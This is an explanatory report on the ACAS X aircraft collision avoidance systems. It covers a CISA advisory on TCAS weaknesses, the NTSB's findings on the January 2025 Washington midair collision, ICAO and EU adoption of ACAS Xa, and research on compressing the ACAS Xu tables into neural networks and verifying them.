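The other weakness lets an attacker with a software-defined radio transmit false position data, which can make nonexistent aircraft appear on the display and may trigger unwanted RAs. CISA does not list ACAS X or anything else as a mitigation. ACAS Xa checks ADS-B broadcasts by interrogating the aircraft, which should help it reject false ones, but this check would probably fail if the attacker could also imitate the replies.

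CISA considers either attack unlikely outside a laboratory because both need very specific conditions, and it knew of no real attacks. A newer transponder also fixes the only weakness that ACAS X is known to remove, so the advisory gives only a modest reason to adopt ACAS X.

### The collision near Washington

Eight days after the advisory, on 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines CRJ700 collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The airliner was circling to land at night, and the aircraft collided about 278 feet above sea level.

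The airliner carried TCAS II, which announced "Traffic, traffic" 19 seconds before the collision. The airline had trained its crews not to manoeuvre in response to a traffic advisory (TA) alone, and the announcement did not include the helicopter's position. The pilots would have had to find the helicopter on the display and then look for it among the city lights while flying a demanding approach. They saw the helicopter about one second before impact.

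TCAS II did not issue an RA because it gives none to a descending aircraft less than 900 feet above the ground. The NTSB traces this limit to the technology available when the system was designed. Aircraft waiting to take off could trigger RAs in aircraft about to land, so the designers switched RAs off at low altitude. Mode S transponders can now report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes it possible to filter out many of these alerts, but the limit has not changed.

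ACAS Xa has the same limit, so it would not have issued an RA either. At the NTSB's request, MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the accident with different equipment and found that ACAS Xa would have given the TA about eight seconds earlier, even without ADS-B data from the helicopter. The laboratory then lowered the limit in the simulation. It ran at least 100 simulations for each condition, varying the sensor errors, and assumed that pilots ignored TAs but followed a first RA after five seconds.

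| Airliner's system | Lowest height for the airliner's RAs | Helicopter's system | Reduction in NMAC risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS II | 300 feet | None | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa | 300 feet | None | More than 90% |
| TCAS II | Unchanged | Draft version of ACAS Xr | More than 50% |

Lowering the limit in TCAS II alone would have removed most of the risk in this encounter. ACAS Xa did even better at the same height, but its optimized table could not help while a fixed limit blocked its RAs. The ACAS Xr result also depended on a limit, because the draft version stopped alerting below 200 feet. The laboratory expected a much larger benefit with a 100-foot limit.

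These percentages come from replaying one accident with variations. They do not show how many unnecessary RAs the lower limit would cause at other airports, or what would happen when a crew near the ground received one. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to evaluate lower limits for ACAS Xa, and to require them only if the evaluation showed they were safe.

The NTSB also simulated a traffic display that receives ADS-B data and announces where the other aircraft is. Such a display would have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds and again 35 seconds before the collision, compared with roughly 27 seconds for ACAS Xa. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position, but ground stations could have relayed it from radar data. However, a traffic display gives no RAs, so the crew would still have had to find the helicopter and decide what to do.

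The NTSB blamed the collision on the FAA for placing a helicopter route close to a runway approach and failing to act on the known risk. It also blamed an overreliance on pilots to keep their aircraft apart by sight. It listed the limits of the collision alerting systems as a contributing factor, not the main cause.

The investigation also suggests that data on ACAS Xa will be useful only if someone examines them for risk as well as for rule violations. Ground receivers had recorded about 15 RAs a month within ten nautical miles of the airport. From mid-2022 to May 2025, an automated FAA system flagged 874 events in the area for review, and the reviewers classified none as an NMAC, although pilots and controllers had repeatedly reported close calls.

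### What the FAA and Congress have done since

The FAA's first step, in March 2025, was to remove the section of the helicopter route beside the airport and restrict the use of some runways during certain helicopter operations. It had rejected further ADS-B requirements in November 2024, but a senior official told the NTSB's hearing that the agency now supported requiring aircraft to receive ADS-B data ("ADS-B In") wherever they must already broadcast their position.

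In January 2026 the NTSB asked the FAA to require ACAS X on new aircraft that must carry TCAS, and to require airlines to retrofit existing ones. It also asked for traffic advisories that announce the other aircraft's position, and for ACAS Xr on all helicopters in the airspace around the busiest airports once RTCA completes the standard.

Congress took up parts of this in two bills. The Senate passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, and the House passed the ALERT Act in April 2026. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section-by-Section*, the House bill required the FAA to evaluate lower alert limits for ACAS Xa. The NTSB had objected to a February version because it did not fully implement the board's recommendations. The evaluation's results would have gone to a rulemaking committee, whereas the NTSB wanted a retrofit requirement if the lower limits proved safe.

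Negotiators announced a combined bill on 7 December 2026, which both chambers still had to vote on. Walsh (2026) reports in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* that aircraft required to broadcast ADS-B would also have to receive it by the end of 2031. The FAA would have to write a plan for advancing ACAS X, which is much less than the installation requirement the NTSB had sought.

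The bill could still make ACAS Xa more effective, because more aircraft would broadcast ADS-B. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), routine military flights would lose their exemption from broadcasting it.

Some airlines are already installing ADS-B In. American Airlines has it on more than 300 Airbus A321s. The German trade report *US-Fluggesellschaften rüsten Flugzeuge mit Anti-Kollisionssystem nach* describes retrofits by the supplier Acron Technologies for US carriers before any legal requirement. These installations show crews more about nearby traffic but do not replace the alerting logic of TCAS II with that of ACAS Xa.

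## How ACAS Xa became an ICAO standard and then law

An airline that flies internationally can replace TCAS II with ACAS Xa only if the countries on its routes accept the new system. Industry bodies published the specification in 2018, ICAO recognized the system in 2022, and the European Union permitted it in 2025.

### The industry specification

RTCA's Special Committee 147 and EUROCAE's Working Group 75 wrote the MOPS for ACAS Xa and Xo together. RTCA published it as DO-385 and EUROCAE as ED-256.

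The specification contains the cost tables and Julia code that describes how to look up the costs, combine them and select an advisory. Manufacturers do not repeat the optimization or choose their own penalties.

Because the specification is written in Julia, a programming language, engineers can run it as well as read it. A manufacturer can write its product in another language, run the same encounter through the product and the specification, and investigate any difference. This helps show that the product follows the standard, but it does not check the standard itself. If a stored cost or a line of the published code is wrong, every product that follows it will have the same fault. The first implementations revealed problems, which is why EUROCAE issued Change 1.

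RTCA and EUROCAE sell these documents, but access is still wider than it was during development, when von Essen and Giannakopoulou had to rebuild an older prototype from its published description.

EUROCAE issued a revised edition, ED-256A, in 2023. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022), which recognized ACAS X, cites the original DO-385 and ED-256. The revision letter matters because the Annex accepts TCAS II equipment built to DO-185B, the specification for version 7.1, but not equipment built to DO-185A, which covers version 7.0. Read literally, the Annex therefore cites the 2018 edition of the ACAS X specification, without the corrections in Change Proposal 1 that EUROCONTROL tested. The practical effect is probably small, because the citations are in notes, which are not a binding part of ICAO's standards, and regulators can require a later edition. The FAA had already put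 the corrections into its approval standard in 2020.

### Review and adoption by ICAO

ICAO's Surveillance Panel drafted the provisions on ACAS X at its third meeting. The Air Navigation Commission, which reviews technical proposals before they reach the ICAO Council, then sent the draft to member states and international organizations as *Proposals for the amendment of Annex 10, Volume IV* (2020).

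| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 March 2020 | The Commission holds its preliminary review |
| 8 April 2020 | ICAO sends out the draft for comment |
| 8 October 2020 | Deadline for comments |
| 25 February 2021 | The Commission holds its final review |
| 7 March 2022 | The Council adopts Amendment 91 |
| 18 July 2022 | The amendment takes effect |
| 3 November 2022 | The amendment becomes applicable |

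ICAO received 57 replies, from 51 states and six international organizations. Those states were only about a quarter of ICAO's members, although 18 of them had seats on the Council. Most comments supported the proposal, and the Commission made some changes before passing it on.

ICAO cited the same evidence throughout these two years. The draft and the adoption letter both refer to simulations in which ACAS Xa reduced NMACs by about 20%, with fewer unnecessary alerts and reversals. Neither mentions EUROCONTROL's validation, which was under way at the same time.

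A majority of member states could still have blocked any part of what the Council adopted by registering disapproval before 18 July 2022. ICAO counted states that did not respond as consenting. A state can also keep rules that differ from a standard, but it must notify ICAO of the "difference", even if its rules are stricter. ICAO therefore describes its standards as having "conditional binding force".

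### An alternative to TCAS II

Annex 6 requires larger airliners to carry ACAS II. Amendment 91, which changed a different annex, placed ACAS X in that category beside TCAS II version 7.1. An airline can therefore meet the requirement with either system, and no one has to install ACAS X. The 2020 draft had called ACAS X an acceptable alternative to "existing ACAS II", but the adopted text describes both systems as ACAS II on equal terms.

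ICAO saw no need to change Annex 6 or its procedures for pilots, on the grounds that ACAS X works with the same hardware and displays advisories in the same way. However, the Annex lists several inputs that only ACAS X requires: the aircraft's own heading, its position and velocity from satellite navigation, and ADS-B messages from other aircraft. If these data do not already reach an aircraft's collision avoidance unit, an installer would have to add the connections.

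### What the Annex specifies

The Annex covers what must be the same, or at least compatible, between aircraft from different manufacturers and countries. It specifies the surveillance a system must perform, the messages it exchanges with other aircraft and the ground, and the overall performance of its logic. It refers readers to the MOPS for the ACAS X logic itself.

Where the two systems differ, the Annex has separate clauses for each.

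| Subject | TCAS II version 7.1 | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity levels | Levels 3 to 7 set RA warning times of 15 to 35 seconds | Levels 1 to 3 only select the operating mode |
| Sensitivity commands from the ground | The system acts on them | The system receives them but ignores the level |
| Timing of a TA | Nominally no more than 20 seconds before the RA | Early enough for the crew to prepare |
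| End of an RA | Tests less strict than those for the alert are met twice in a row | The intruder is no longer a threat |
| Use of ADS-B | Optional | Built in, but only validated data can produce an RA |
| Broadcast of an active RA | About every 8 seconds in most units | About every second |

The effect of the optimized table is clearest in the sensitivity levels. ACAS X has no warning-time threshold to adjust, so it keeps only three levels, for standby, TAs alone, and TAs with RAs. ICAO's draft explains that ACAS X alerts come from "a numeric lookup table optimized in accordance to a probabilistic model" of the airspace. The draft printed such explanations beside the proposed clauses, but ICAO left them out of the adopted text.

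This change also removes one of the weaknesses CISA reported in TCAS II, that a false ground station can turn off RAs. ICAO requires ACAS X to accept sensitivity commands so that ground stations need no modification, but forbids it from using the level in those commands.

Some of the clauses for ACAS X are much less precise than their TCAS II counterparts. The TCAS II clause limits how early a TA can come to 20 seconds before an RA, which a tester can measure. The ACAS X clause requires the TA to come early enough for the crew to prepare, which is a matter of judgement, although a note gives the same 20 seconds as the nominal maximum. The ACAS X rule for ending an RA depends on when an aircraft stops being a threat, which the logic determines. A regulator who wants to check these points has to consult the MOPS.

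Under the coordination rules, TCAS II or ACAS X may reverse an RA because of inadequate predicted separation only once per intruder in an encounter. This matches the infinite penalty that Holland and colleagues put on a further reversal. The two systems differ slightly in which aircraft may begin the reversal. Between two aircraft with TCAS II, the one with the lower Mode S address may do so at any time, and the other reverses only when it receives a message telling it to. With ACAS X, the aircraft with the higher address can also begin a reversal, but only if no restriction from the other aircraft is in force.

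For ACAS Xo, the Annex introduces a "do not alert" designation. If an aircraft on a parallel approach has this designation, the crew receives no alerts about it. ICAO said its Xo provisions only make room for future operations.

### Messages to the ground

When a crew receives an RA, the transponder can report it to ground stations, and many countries record these reports to monitor how often RAs occur. ACAS X needed a new report format because it has a different set of advisories.

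In the new format, one bit gives the direction and the next four give the type of advisory. The sequence 0 0100 means "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", and 1 0100 means "descend" at the same rate. Changing the last four bits to 0110 strengthens the instruction. Other bits record whether the aircraft was too low for some or all RAs, and whether the system withheld an RA from the crew because of an Xo designation.

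TCAS II uses some of the same bits for other purposes, so the receiving software must first read a two-bit field that identifies the system (0 for TCAS II, 1 for ACAS X). Older software that ignores this field could misread reports from ACAS Xa. ICAO therefore told states with monitoring programmes to update their software and train their incident investigators. Europe's case for ACAS Xa depends partly on how often pilots follow their RAs, so errors in these records would affect that case.

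### The performance standard

Section 4.4 of the Annex's chapter on collision avoidance specifies how well the logic of any ACAS II system must reduce collision risk and limit disruption to traffic. According to a note, these requirements are based on the performance of TCAS II version 7.1. The Annex therefore holds ACAS X to the standard of the system it may replace and no higher, so a future revision of ACAS X could lose some of its advantage over TCAS II and still comply.

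ICAO changed the wording of a second note, which compares the two systems, between draft and adoption. The draft stated that ACAS X performed better than TCAS II version 7.1 "in all categories listed in Section 4.4", and the accompanying explanation said evaluations had shown this. The adopted note states only that ACAS X's performance is improved, and refers readers to ICAO's ACAS manual. The adoption letter does not explain the change. The shorter statement is easier to reconcile with EUROCONTROL's results, in which ACAS Xa was safer overall but less safe in encounters between equipped aircraft at some altitudes.

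### Corrections to the existing rules

While drafting the new provisions, the panel also reviewed the old ones and found errors. One concerned the Annex's limits on the probability of a false track, meaning a track that does not correspond to any real aircraft. The limit rose from 1% to 1.2% for aircraft with older transponders, and from one in a million to one in a thousand for aircraft with Mode S transponders.

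On paper, the second change makes the requirement a thousand times weaker. ICAO presents both changes as corrections of figures that were wrong for existing systems, so the new limits describe equipment already in use and are not a concession to ACAS X. The corrections also mean that TCAS II had operated for years under a published limit that did not match its performance.

ICAO also had to correct the Annex's definition of a track. The definition required at least three measurements, but ACAS X can establish a track from two, so ICAO removed the number.

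Amendment 91 also dealt with a fault in TCAS II units that follow distant aircraft by ADS-B. When such a unit switches to interrogating an approaching aircraft, it may still hold some of the broadcast position data. Varying delays in the other aircraft's equipment can make those positions jump, which can produce a false RA. Manufacturers and regulators had already introduced a fix, and the amendment aligned the Annex with it by requiring protection against leftover ADS-B data.

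### Putting the amendment into national rules

ICAO's standards apply to airlines only once states put them into their own regulations. ICAO expected this to take many states one or two years, at minimal cost to them, since the amendment only added an option.

ICAO also expected no change to the questions it uses to audit how well states oversee aviation safety, so its auditors were given no new question about how a regulator had assessed an alerting table produced by optimization. This is consistent with treating ACAS X as another form of ACAS II. It also left any closer examination of the table to the industry committees and the few regulators with the resources to do it.

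Some states, including Fiji, copy the Annex into their own rules. *Adoption of Amendment 92 to Annex 10, Vol IV* (2026), a notice from Fiji's aviation authority (CAAF), states that the latest edition of the country's rules includes every amendment up to number 92. Those rules therefore include the provisions on ACAS X.

### The United States

The FAA issued TSO-C219 in February 2020, a month before ICAO's Air Navigation Commission first considered the proposal. A technical standard order (TSO) sets the minimum performance for a type of equipment. A manufacturer that meets it is authorized to produce the equipment, but installing it on a particular aircraft model requires separate approval.

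The FAA did not need a new operating rule for ACAS Xa because section 121.356 of the US federal aviation regulations, which applies to airlines, already accepts either TCAS II or an equivalent collision avoidance system that can coordinate with it.

ICAO treats TCAS II and ACAS X as equal options, but the FAA no longer accepts new TCAS II designs, so a manufacturer that wants US approval for a completely new design has to build ACAS X.

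### The European Union

In Europe, Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011 required larger turbine-powered aeroplanes to carry ACAS II with version 7.1 of the collision avoidance logic. This excluded ACAS Xa regardless of what ICAO decided, so the EU had to change its own rules.

EASA consulted on the change in 2023. After EUROCONTROL completed its validation, EASA issued Opinion No 03/2024, a formal recommendation to the European Commission. The Commission then adopted Regulation (EU) 2025/343, which entered into force on 10 March 2025, just over three years after the ICAO Council's vote. Like the Annex, the regulation allows ACAS Xa but does not require it.

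The NTSB found that the delay slowed adoption outside Europe too, but the delay also led to the most detailed public comparison of the two systems. ICAO had recognized ACAS X based on a single average improvement and some general statements about alerts, whereas Europe identified specific weaknesses in its separate assessment.

The EU left out ACAS Xo because nobody had assessed it for European airspace. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide*, published a month after the regulation took effect, lists Xo with Xa as approved for Europe, but the regulation prevails.

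### ACAS Xu and later amendments

ACAS Xu would belong to ACAS III, ICAO's separate category for systems that can advise turns as well as climbs and descents. RTCA and EUROCAE published MOPS for Xu in 2020, as DO-386 and ED-275, but Amendment 91 covers only Xa and Xo.

The amendment prepares for other versions. It reserves a code for ACAS III in the field that identifies the system, and sets aside two bits for unmanned aircraft, possibly to indicate which aircraft has priority. It also defines messages such as "do not turn left", although a system without horizontal advisories must set those fields to zero. ACAS X can already coordinate through ADS-B with future equipment that cannot use the normal Mode S link, so an airliner with ACAS Xa should be able to coordinate with some of these systems once they enter service.

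Standards for ACAS III have taken longer. The Surveillance Panel considered a proposal for them at its fourth meeting, and its work programme listed target dates of 2023, 2024 and 2026 for ACAS X provisions. At its fifth meeting, in September 2023, the panel endorsed a package of changes to the Annex. The title page reproduced in ICAO's *Proposal for Amendment (PfA) to Annex 10, Volume IV* (2024) lists the "introduction of ACAS III technical provisions" among them.

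Amendment 92 came out of that meeting. The ICAO Council adopted it on 25 March 2026, and it was to become applicable on 26 November. CAAF's summary of its purpose describes changes to transponders, ADS-B and the use of radio frequencies, but does not mention ACAS III. Neither does the description of the amendment in the Council of the European Union's *EU coordination for the 237th session of the ICAO Council* (2026), which sets out the EU's position before the vote. The ICAO Council therefore appears not to have adopted the ACAS III provisions with the rest of the package.

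Amendment 92 still affects collision avoidance in smaller ways. A transponder and an ACAS unit on the same aircraft both use 1090 MHz, so stray power from an idle transponder can interfere with the ACAS unit's reception. The amendment limits that power to −70 dBm when the aircraft has an ACAS unit, a hundredth of what it allows otherwise. It also adds a transponder code, 7400, that a remotely piloted aircraft can transmit after losing its control link.

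The panel returned to ACAS III at its sixth meeting in March 2026. According to ICAO (2026), the panel adopted new material for the ACAS manual, which offers guidance but does not set standards. The material explains horizontal advisories, advisories that combine a turn with a climb or descent, and how ACAS III coordinates with other aircraft. The panel also proposed further changes to the Annex, including correcting a field that could cause receivers to misidentify ACAS-equipped aircraft. Its next full meeting is due in March 2028.

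| Version | Position in Annex 10 |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | Accepted as ACAS II since November 2022 |
| ACAS Xo | Accepted as additional modes of Xa equipment |
| ACAS Xu | Not covered by Amendment 91; the panel endorsed ACAS III provisions in 2023, but the Council has apparently not adopted them |
| ACAS sXu | Not covered by Amendment 91 |
| ACAS Xr | Not covered by Amendment 91; RTCA had not finished the equipment standard in January 2026 |

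## Replacing the ACAS Xu table with neural networks

The ACAS Xu table is too large for the computers that aircraft normally carry. To shrink it, researchers from Stanford University, Johns Hopkins University and Lincoln Laboratory trained neural networks to reproduce its values. They worked with an early prototype of the horizontal logic, the part of ACAS Xu that advises turns.

### Why turns need a larger table

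Besides the countdown and the previous advisory, the 2011 vertical prototype needed only three variables. The horizontal table needs five, because the effect of a turn depends on where the intruder is, which way it is heading and how fast both aircraft are flying. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, give these ranges for the prototype:

| Input | Range |
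|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 0–60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) |
| Direction of the intruder, measured from own heading | −180° to 180° |
| Intruder's heading relative to own heading | −180° to 180° |
| Own speed | 100–1,200 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | 0–1,200 feet per second |
| Time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (τ) | nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds |
| Previous advisory | five values |

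The five advisories are "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn either way at 3 degrees per second.

If the two additional geometric variables had 21 values each, as altitude and vertical speed did in 2011, the table would be 441 times larger. In *Airborne collision avoidance with three-dimensional policy*, Corteguera (2020) identifies this growth as a general limit of dynamic programming, which requires designers to divide every continuous variable into steps.

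### How large the table is

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the optimization produces hundreds of gigabytes of scores. The designers then made the table 180 times smaller by removing grid points in regions where the scores vary smoothly. It still had 120 million states with five scores each, or 600 million numbers. At four bytes per number, that is 2.4 GB, which implies about 430 GB before the reduction.

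Other figures for the reduced table are higher. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) mentions a 3.23 GB file, which presumably contains more than the scores. Pagetti (2023) gives 4 GB. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives over 2 GB for the horizontal table and at least 4 GB to embed the system, so the 4 GB figure probably includes other data, such as the vertical tables.

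Estimates of the available memory also differ. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen found no formal limit for older avionics but considered it sufficient to get the stored scores under 120 MB. Christensen and colleagues cite a recent flight management computer with 512 MB of memory in total. The table exceeds both figures. Modern hardware could hold it, but certifying a new aircraft computer is slow and expensive.

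This problem was less severe for ACAS Xa. Many states in its smaller vertical tables have identical scores, so engineers could compress them in blocks. They also found that two bytes per score were enough. With two-byte scores, the horizontal ACAS Xu table would still take up 1.2 GB.

### Folding, trees and networks

In 2016 the researchers tried two ways of shrinking the table. The first, "origami compression", removes repeated data. They split the table into 25 smaller ones, one for each pair of previous and new advisories, and subtracted a baseline from each. Tables that were then nearly identical could share a single copy. Mirror-image tables could also share one, because a left turn in one encounter corresponds to a right turn in its reflection. Accepting looser matches saved more memory but changed more advisories.

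The second method was a neural network. The 2018 paper also tried decision trees, which reach a score through a series of yes-or-no comparisons.

| Method | Size | States in which the best advisory changes |
|---|---|---|
| Origami, closest matching | 813 MB | 0.34% |
| Origami, loosest matching | 173 MB | 11.6% |
| Decision trees | up to 100 MB | more than 6% |
| One neural network | 2.4 MB | 2.1% |

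Origami with close matching reproduced the original table most faithfully, but the compressed table was still far larger than the 120 MB target. The neural network was far smaller than any origami table and changed fewer advisories than the origami table with the loosest matching. One decision tree was almost as small as the network, at 2.56 MB, but trees of up to 100 MB all changed at least about three times as many advisories as the network, and only larger trees matched its accuracy.

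### Training a network to copy the table

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. This one passes the seven inputs through six hidden layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The final layer produces five scores, one per advisory. In these papers the advisory with the highest score is generally the best, whereas earlier descriptions of ACAS X use costs, where the lowest is best.

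The network replaces the table's 600 million scores with about 600,000 parameters. Training starts with random parameters and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the difference between the network's scores and the table's. This took 1,200 passes through the table, which ran for four days on four graphics processors. The researchers trained and checked the network on the whole table because they aimed to copy all of it. Developers usually hold back some data to test a network on unfamiliar cases.

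They had to choose how to measure the error. The usual measure, mean squared error, ignores whether a mistake changes the advisory. Suppose the best two scores in some state are close together, as in this hypothetical example:

| | Weak left | Strong left | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | −1.00 | −1.05 | Weak left |
| First copy | −0.96 | −1.09 | Weak left |
| Second copy | −1.04 | −1.01 | Strong left |

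Every score in both copies is off by 0.04, so their squared errors are equal, but only the second changes the advisory. Julian and colleagues therefore increased the penalty for scoring the best advisory too low or any other advisory too high. The increase is four times as large for the best advisory because there are four other advisories. With this asymmetric loss, the network kept 90% to 94% of the table's turn advisories, compared with 72% to 74% under ordinary squared error.

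The network has to output a score for each advisory because ACAS Xu averages the scores over several possible states to allow for sensor errors, and combines them when there are several intruders. Training the network only to pick the right advisory would have been simpler.

The network agrees with the table on 98% of advisories overall, but it changes between 6% and 10% of turn advisories, three to five times the overall rate of 2%. Overall agreement is high because the correct advisory in most of the table is "clear of conflict", which the network rarely gets wrong.

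### Simulating the single network

The researchers then ran the table and the network through 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor errors, weighted by how likely each encounter is in real airspace.

| | Original table | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| NMACs per 100,000 encounters | 15.5 | 12.7 |
| Encounters with an alert | 55.5% | 53.1% |
| Encounters with a reversal | 0.74% | 0.69% |

The network had 18% fewer NMACs than the table. If all encounters had equal weight, the rates would mean about 232 NMACs with the table and 191 with the network. That difference is two standard errors if the counts were independent, so the evidence for an improvement is moderate. Julian and colleagues also warn that these encounters concentrate on near misses, so the reduction in alerts may not hold in ordinary traffic.

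The network can outperform the table it was trained to copy because the table has a weakness between grid points. In these tests, the ACAS Xu table used the scores at the nearest grid point, so its advisories changed in abrupt steps, whereas the network's scores change continuously. In one encounter both systems advised a left turn, but the network did so earlier and its aircraft passed in front of the intruder. The aircraft using the table turned too late, reversed to try to pass behind, and had an NMAC. Blending the scores of several neighbouring points, as the 2011 vertical prototype did, might have given the table some of the same benefit, but the comparison did not test this.

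### From one network to 45

The single network took 0.6 milliseconds on a modern computer to score one state, about 50 times as long as a table lookup. The 2016 paper reports 0.32 milliseconds, about 100 times as long as a lookup, or 0.077 milliseconds with a faster mathematical library, so the slowdown depends heavily on the implementation. Speed matters because ACAS Xu may have to track 30 intruders and consider several possible states for each, which requires hundreds of calculations every second on older hardware.

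The researchers first tried deleting the weakest connections, 2% at a time, and retraining after each step. By the time 60% were gone, the errors had doubled, and the gain in speed would still have been too small.

Splitting the table worked better. There are nine values of τ and five previous advisories, so they divided it into 45 parts and trained a separate network on each. Only one network runs for any given state, and it needs just the five geometric inputs. The best-known versions have six hidden layers of 50 units, as Bak and Tran describe. The number of parameters in each follows from the connections between layers, plus one constant per unit:

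- inputs to first hidden layer: 5 × 50 + 50 = 300
- between the six hidden layers: 5 × (50 × 50 + 50) = 12,750
- last hidden layer to outputs: 50 × 5 + 5 = 255

Each network has 13,305 parameters, and all 45 together have 598,725, almost the same number as the single large network. Each one replaces about 13.3 million scores, which cover about 2.7 million states.

The 2018 paper describes slightly smaller networks, with 45 units per layer and about 11,000 parameters. But *MUC-G4*, a 2025 paper on verifying compressed networks, reports 300 hidden units in each standard benchmark network, which matches six layers of 50. The networks described by *MUC-G4* and by Bak and Tran therefore differ in size from those in the published simulations, so the simulation results below may not apply exactly to the networks that researchers later verified.

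### Repairing the copy

By this time the designers had updated the table to reduce split advisories, in which the system announces "clear of conflict" too early and then has to alert again. Julian and colleagues compared the updated table with three generations of the 45 networks in 10 million encounters.

| | NMACs per 100,000 | Alerts | Reversals | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 14.7 | 67.1% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
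| First 45 networks | 18.5 | 56.7% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| After removing a penalty from the training data | 15.6 | 61.0% | 4.4% | 7.5% |
| After also training with online costs | 14.5 | 65.1% | 3.1% | 8.0% |

The first 45 networks had 25% more NMACs than the table. One cause was an abrupt jump in the scores. After an alert, the table penalizes "clear of conflict" if the aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other on their current courses. With the intruder at position (x, y) relative to the own aircraft and moving at relative velocity (u, w), the time to the closest approach and the distance at that time are:

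t = −(x × u + y × w) ÷ (u² + w²)

d = √((x + t × u)² + (y + t × w)²)

Suppose an intruder is 10,000 feet ahead and 3,000 feet to one side, closing head-on at 500 feet per second. Then t is 20 seconds and d is 3,000 feet, so the penalty applies. At 4,100 feet to one side, it would not. Far from the intruder, the score drops from about zero to −15 or lower where the penalty begins. A network of this kind computes a continuous function, so it can only approximate the drop with a steep slope. Because every parameter affects many states, training the network to fit the drop also made its scores less accurate elsewhere.

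The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and used the formula to apply it to the network's output, so the repaired system consists of a set of networks and a hand-coded calculation.

The other problem was that the online costs, which adjust scores during flight, changed the network's choice of advisory less often than the table's, because the asymmetric loss had widened the gap between the network's best score and the next. One of these costs discourages weak turns and "clear of conflict" after a strong turn advisory. In the final version, the researchers added the online costs before deciding which advisory the training should treat as best.

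The final networks needed 3% less computing time than the table but reversed advisories 16% more often. They had 1.4% fewer NMACs, a difference of about 0.4 standard errors if the encounters have equal weight and the counts are independent. This is too small to distinguish from chance, so the 18% improvement from the first study did not carry over to the 45 networks. The simulations support the claim that the networks perform about as well as the table, but not that they are safer.

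### What changes when a network replaces a table

The remaining errors tend to lie along the boundaries between advisories, where the best two scores are so close that a small error can swap them. Some of these swaps are harmless because the two advisories are almost equally good according to the table. But a boundary can separate a left turn from a right turn, and an aircraft that switches between them may lose the time it needs to avoid a collision.

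The network also reproduces the table's ranking less accurately below the top advisory. In the 2016 study, it changed the ranking of the best two advisories in 24% of states. This could matter when a coordination message rules out the best advisory and the system has to use another.

Between grid points, the table applies a fixed rule to nearby stored scores, so a reviewer who knows the rule and the scores can work out the output for any situation. A network that matches the table at every grid point could still give a different advisory between two of them, because no stored scores constrain it there. Checking all 120 million states therefore does not cover every situation an aircraft might meet. The 45-way split can also make the scores jump, because the system may switch to a separately trained network when τ or the previous advisory changes.

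A network is also harder to correct than a table. An engineer can change one table entry and affect only the situations near it, whereas changing an early weight in a network can alter advisories throughout its range. In the pruning experiment, for example, changes were scattered across the whole policy. Julian and colleagues acknowledged that simulation could not guarantee correct behaviour in every state and proposed mathematical verification of the networks.

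### What the ACAS Xu specification contains

The published ACAS Xu specification uses lookup tables, not neural networks. The algorithm volume of EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu* (2020), published by RTCA as DO-386, refers readers elsewhere for "the process of optimizing the lookup tables". It gives the algorithms in Julia, as the ACAS Xa specification does. An optional appendix on "Offline-TABLE Scaling" lets manufacturers stretch or shrink the encounter geometry to make alerts more or less sensitive.

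The standard appeared four years after the first compression paper. The FAA sponsored that research and a Lincoln Laboratory engineer took part in it, so the ACAS X developers knew about the networks. NASA's first ACAS Xu flights, in 2014, predate the paper, so they are not evidence about the networks.

The standardized system also does more than the 45 research networks, which replace only the scores in an early table for horizontal maneuvers. The system has one module for climbs and descents and another for turns, and it tracks other aircraft with several kinds of sensor.

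A manufacturer might still want to use networks to save memory. EUROCAE requires a separate safety case even for the optional changes in its own appendix, because its test suite does not cover them. Replacing the tables with networks that approximate them would presumably require at least as much.

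## Proofs about a network's single outputs

A proof can cover every input in a chosen range, whereas simulation tests only some of them. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for finding such proofs and tried it on the 45 prototype ACAS Xu networks, which two of the team had helped build. This Katz is Guy Katz, not the lead author of *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*.

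The proofs cover open-loop properties, which concern only what a network outputs for a given set of inputs at one moment. One such property is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead and approaching. Open-loop properties do not cover how the aircraft move afterwards, which also affects whether they collide.

### Why the number of cases explodes

Each hidden unit in these networks applies a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit) to its weighted sum:

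ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

A unit is "active" if its sum is positive, so that ReLU leaves it unchanged, and "inactive" if ReLU replaces it with zero. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a set of linear formulas, and a computer can check a property by solving linear inequalities. But 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one by one.

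A tiny network with two units shows both the difficulty and the way around it:

output = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

The quickest way to bound the output is to track the lowest and highest value of each unit. Both units output between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2. This is correct but loose, because the units share the input x and cannot both output 1. Splitting into cases gives the exact answer:

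- if x ≥ 0, the output is x + 0, which is at most 1
- if x ≤ 0, the output is 0 + (−x), which is also at most 1

Two units could have four combinations of states, but here the state of one determines the state of the other, so only two cases need checking. A good verifier searches for such dependencies.

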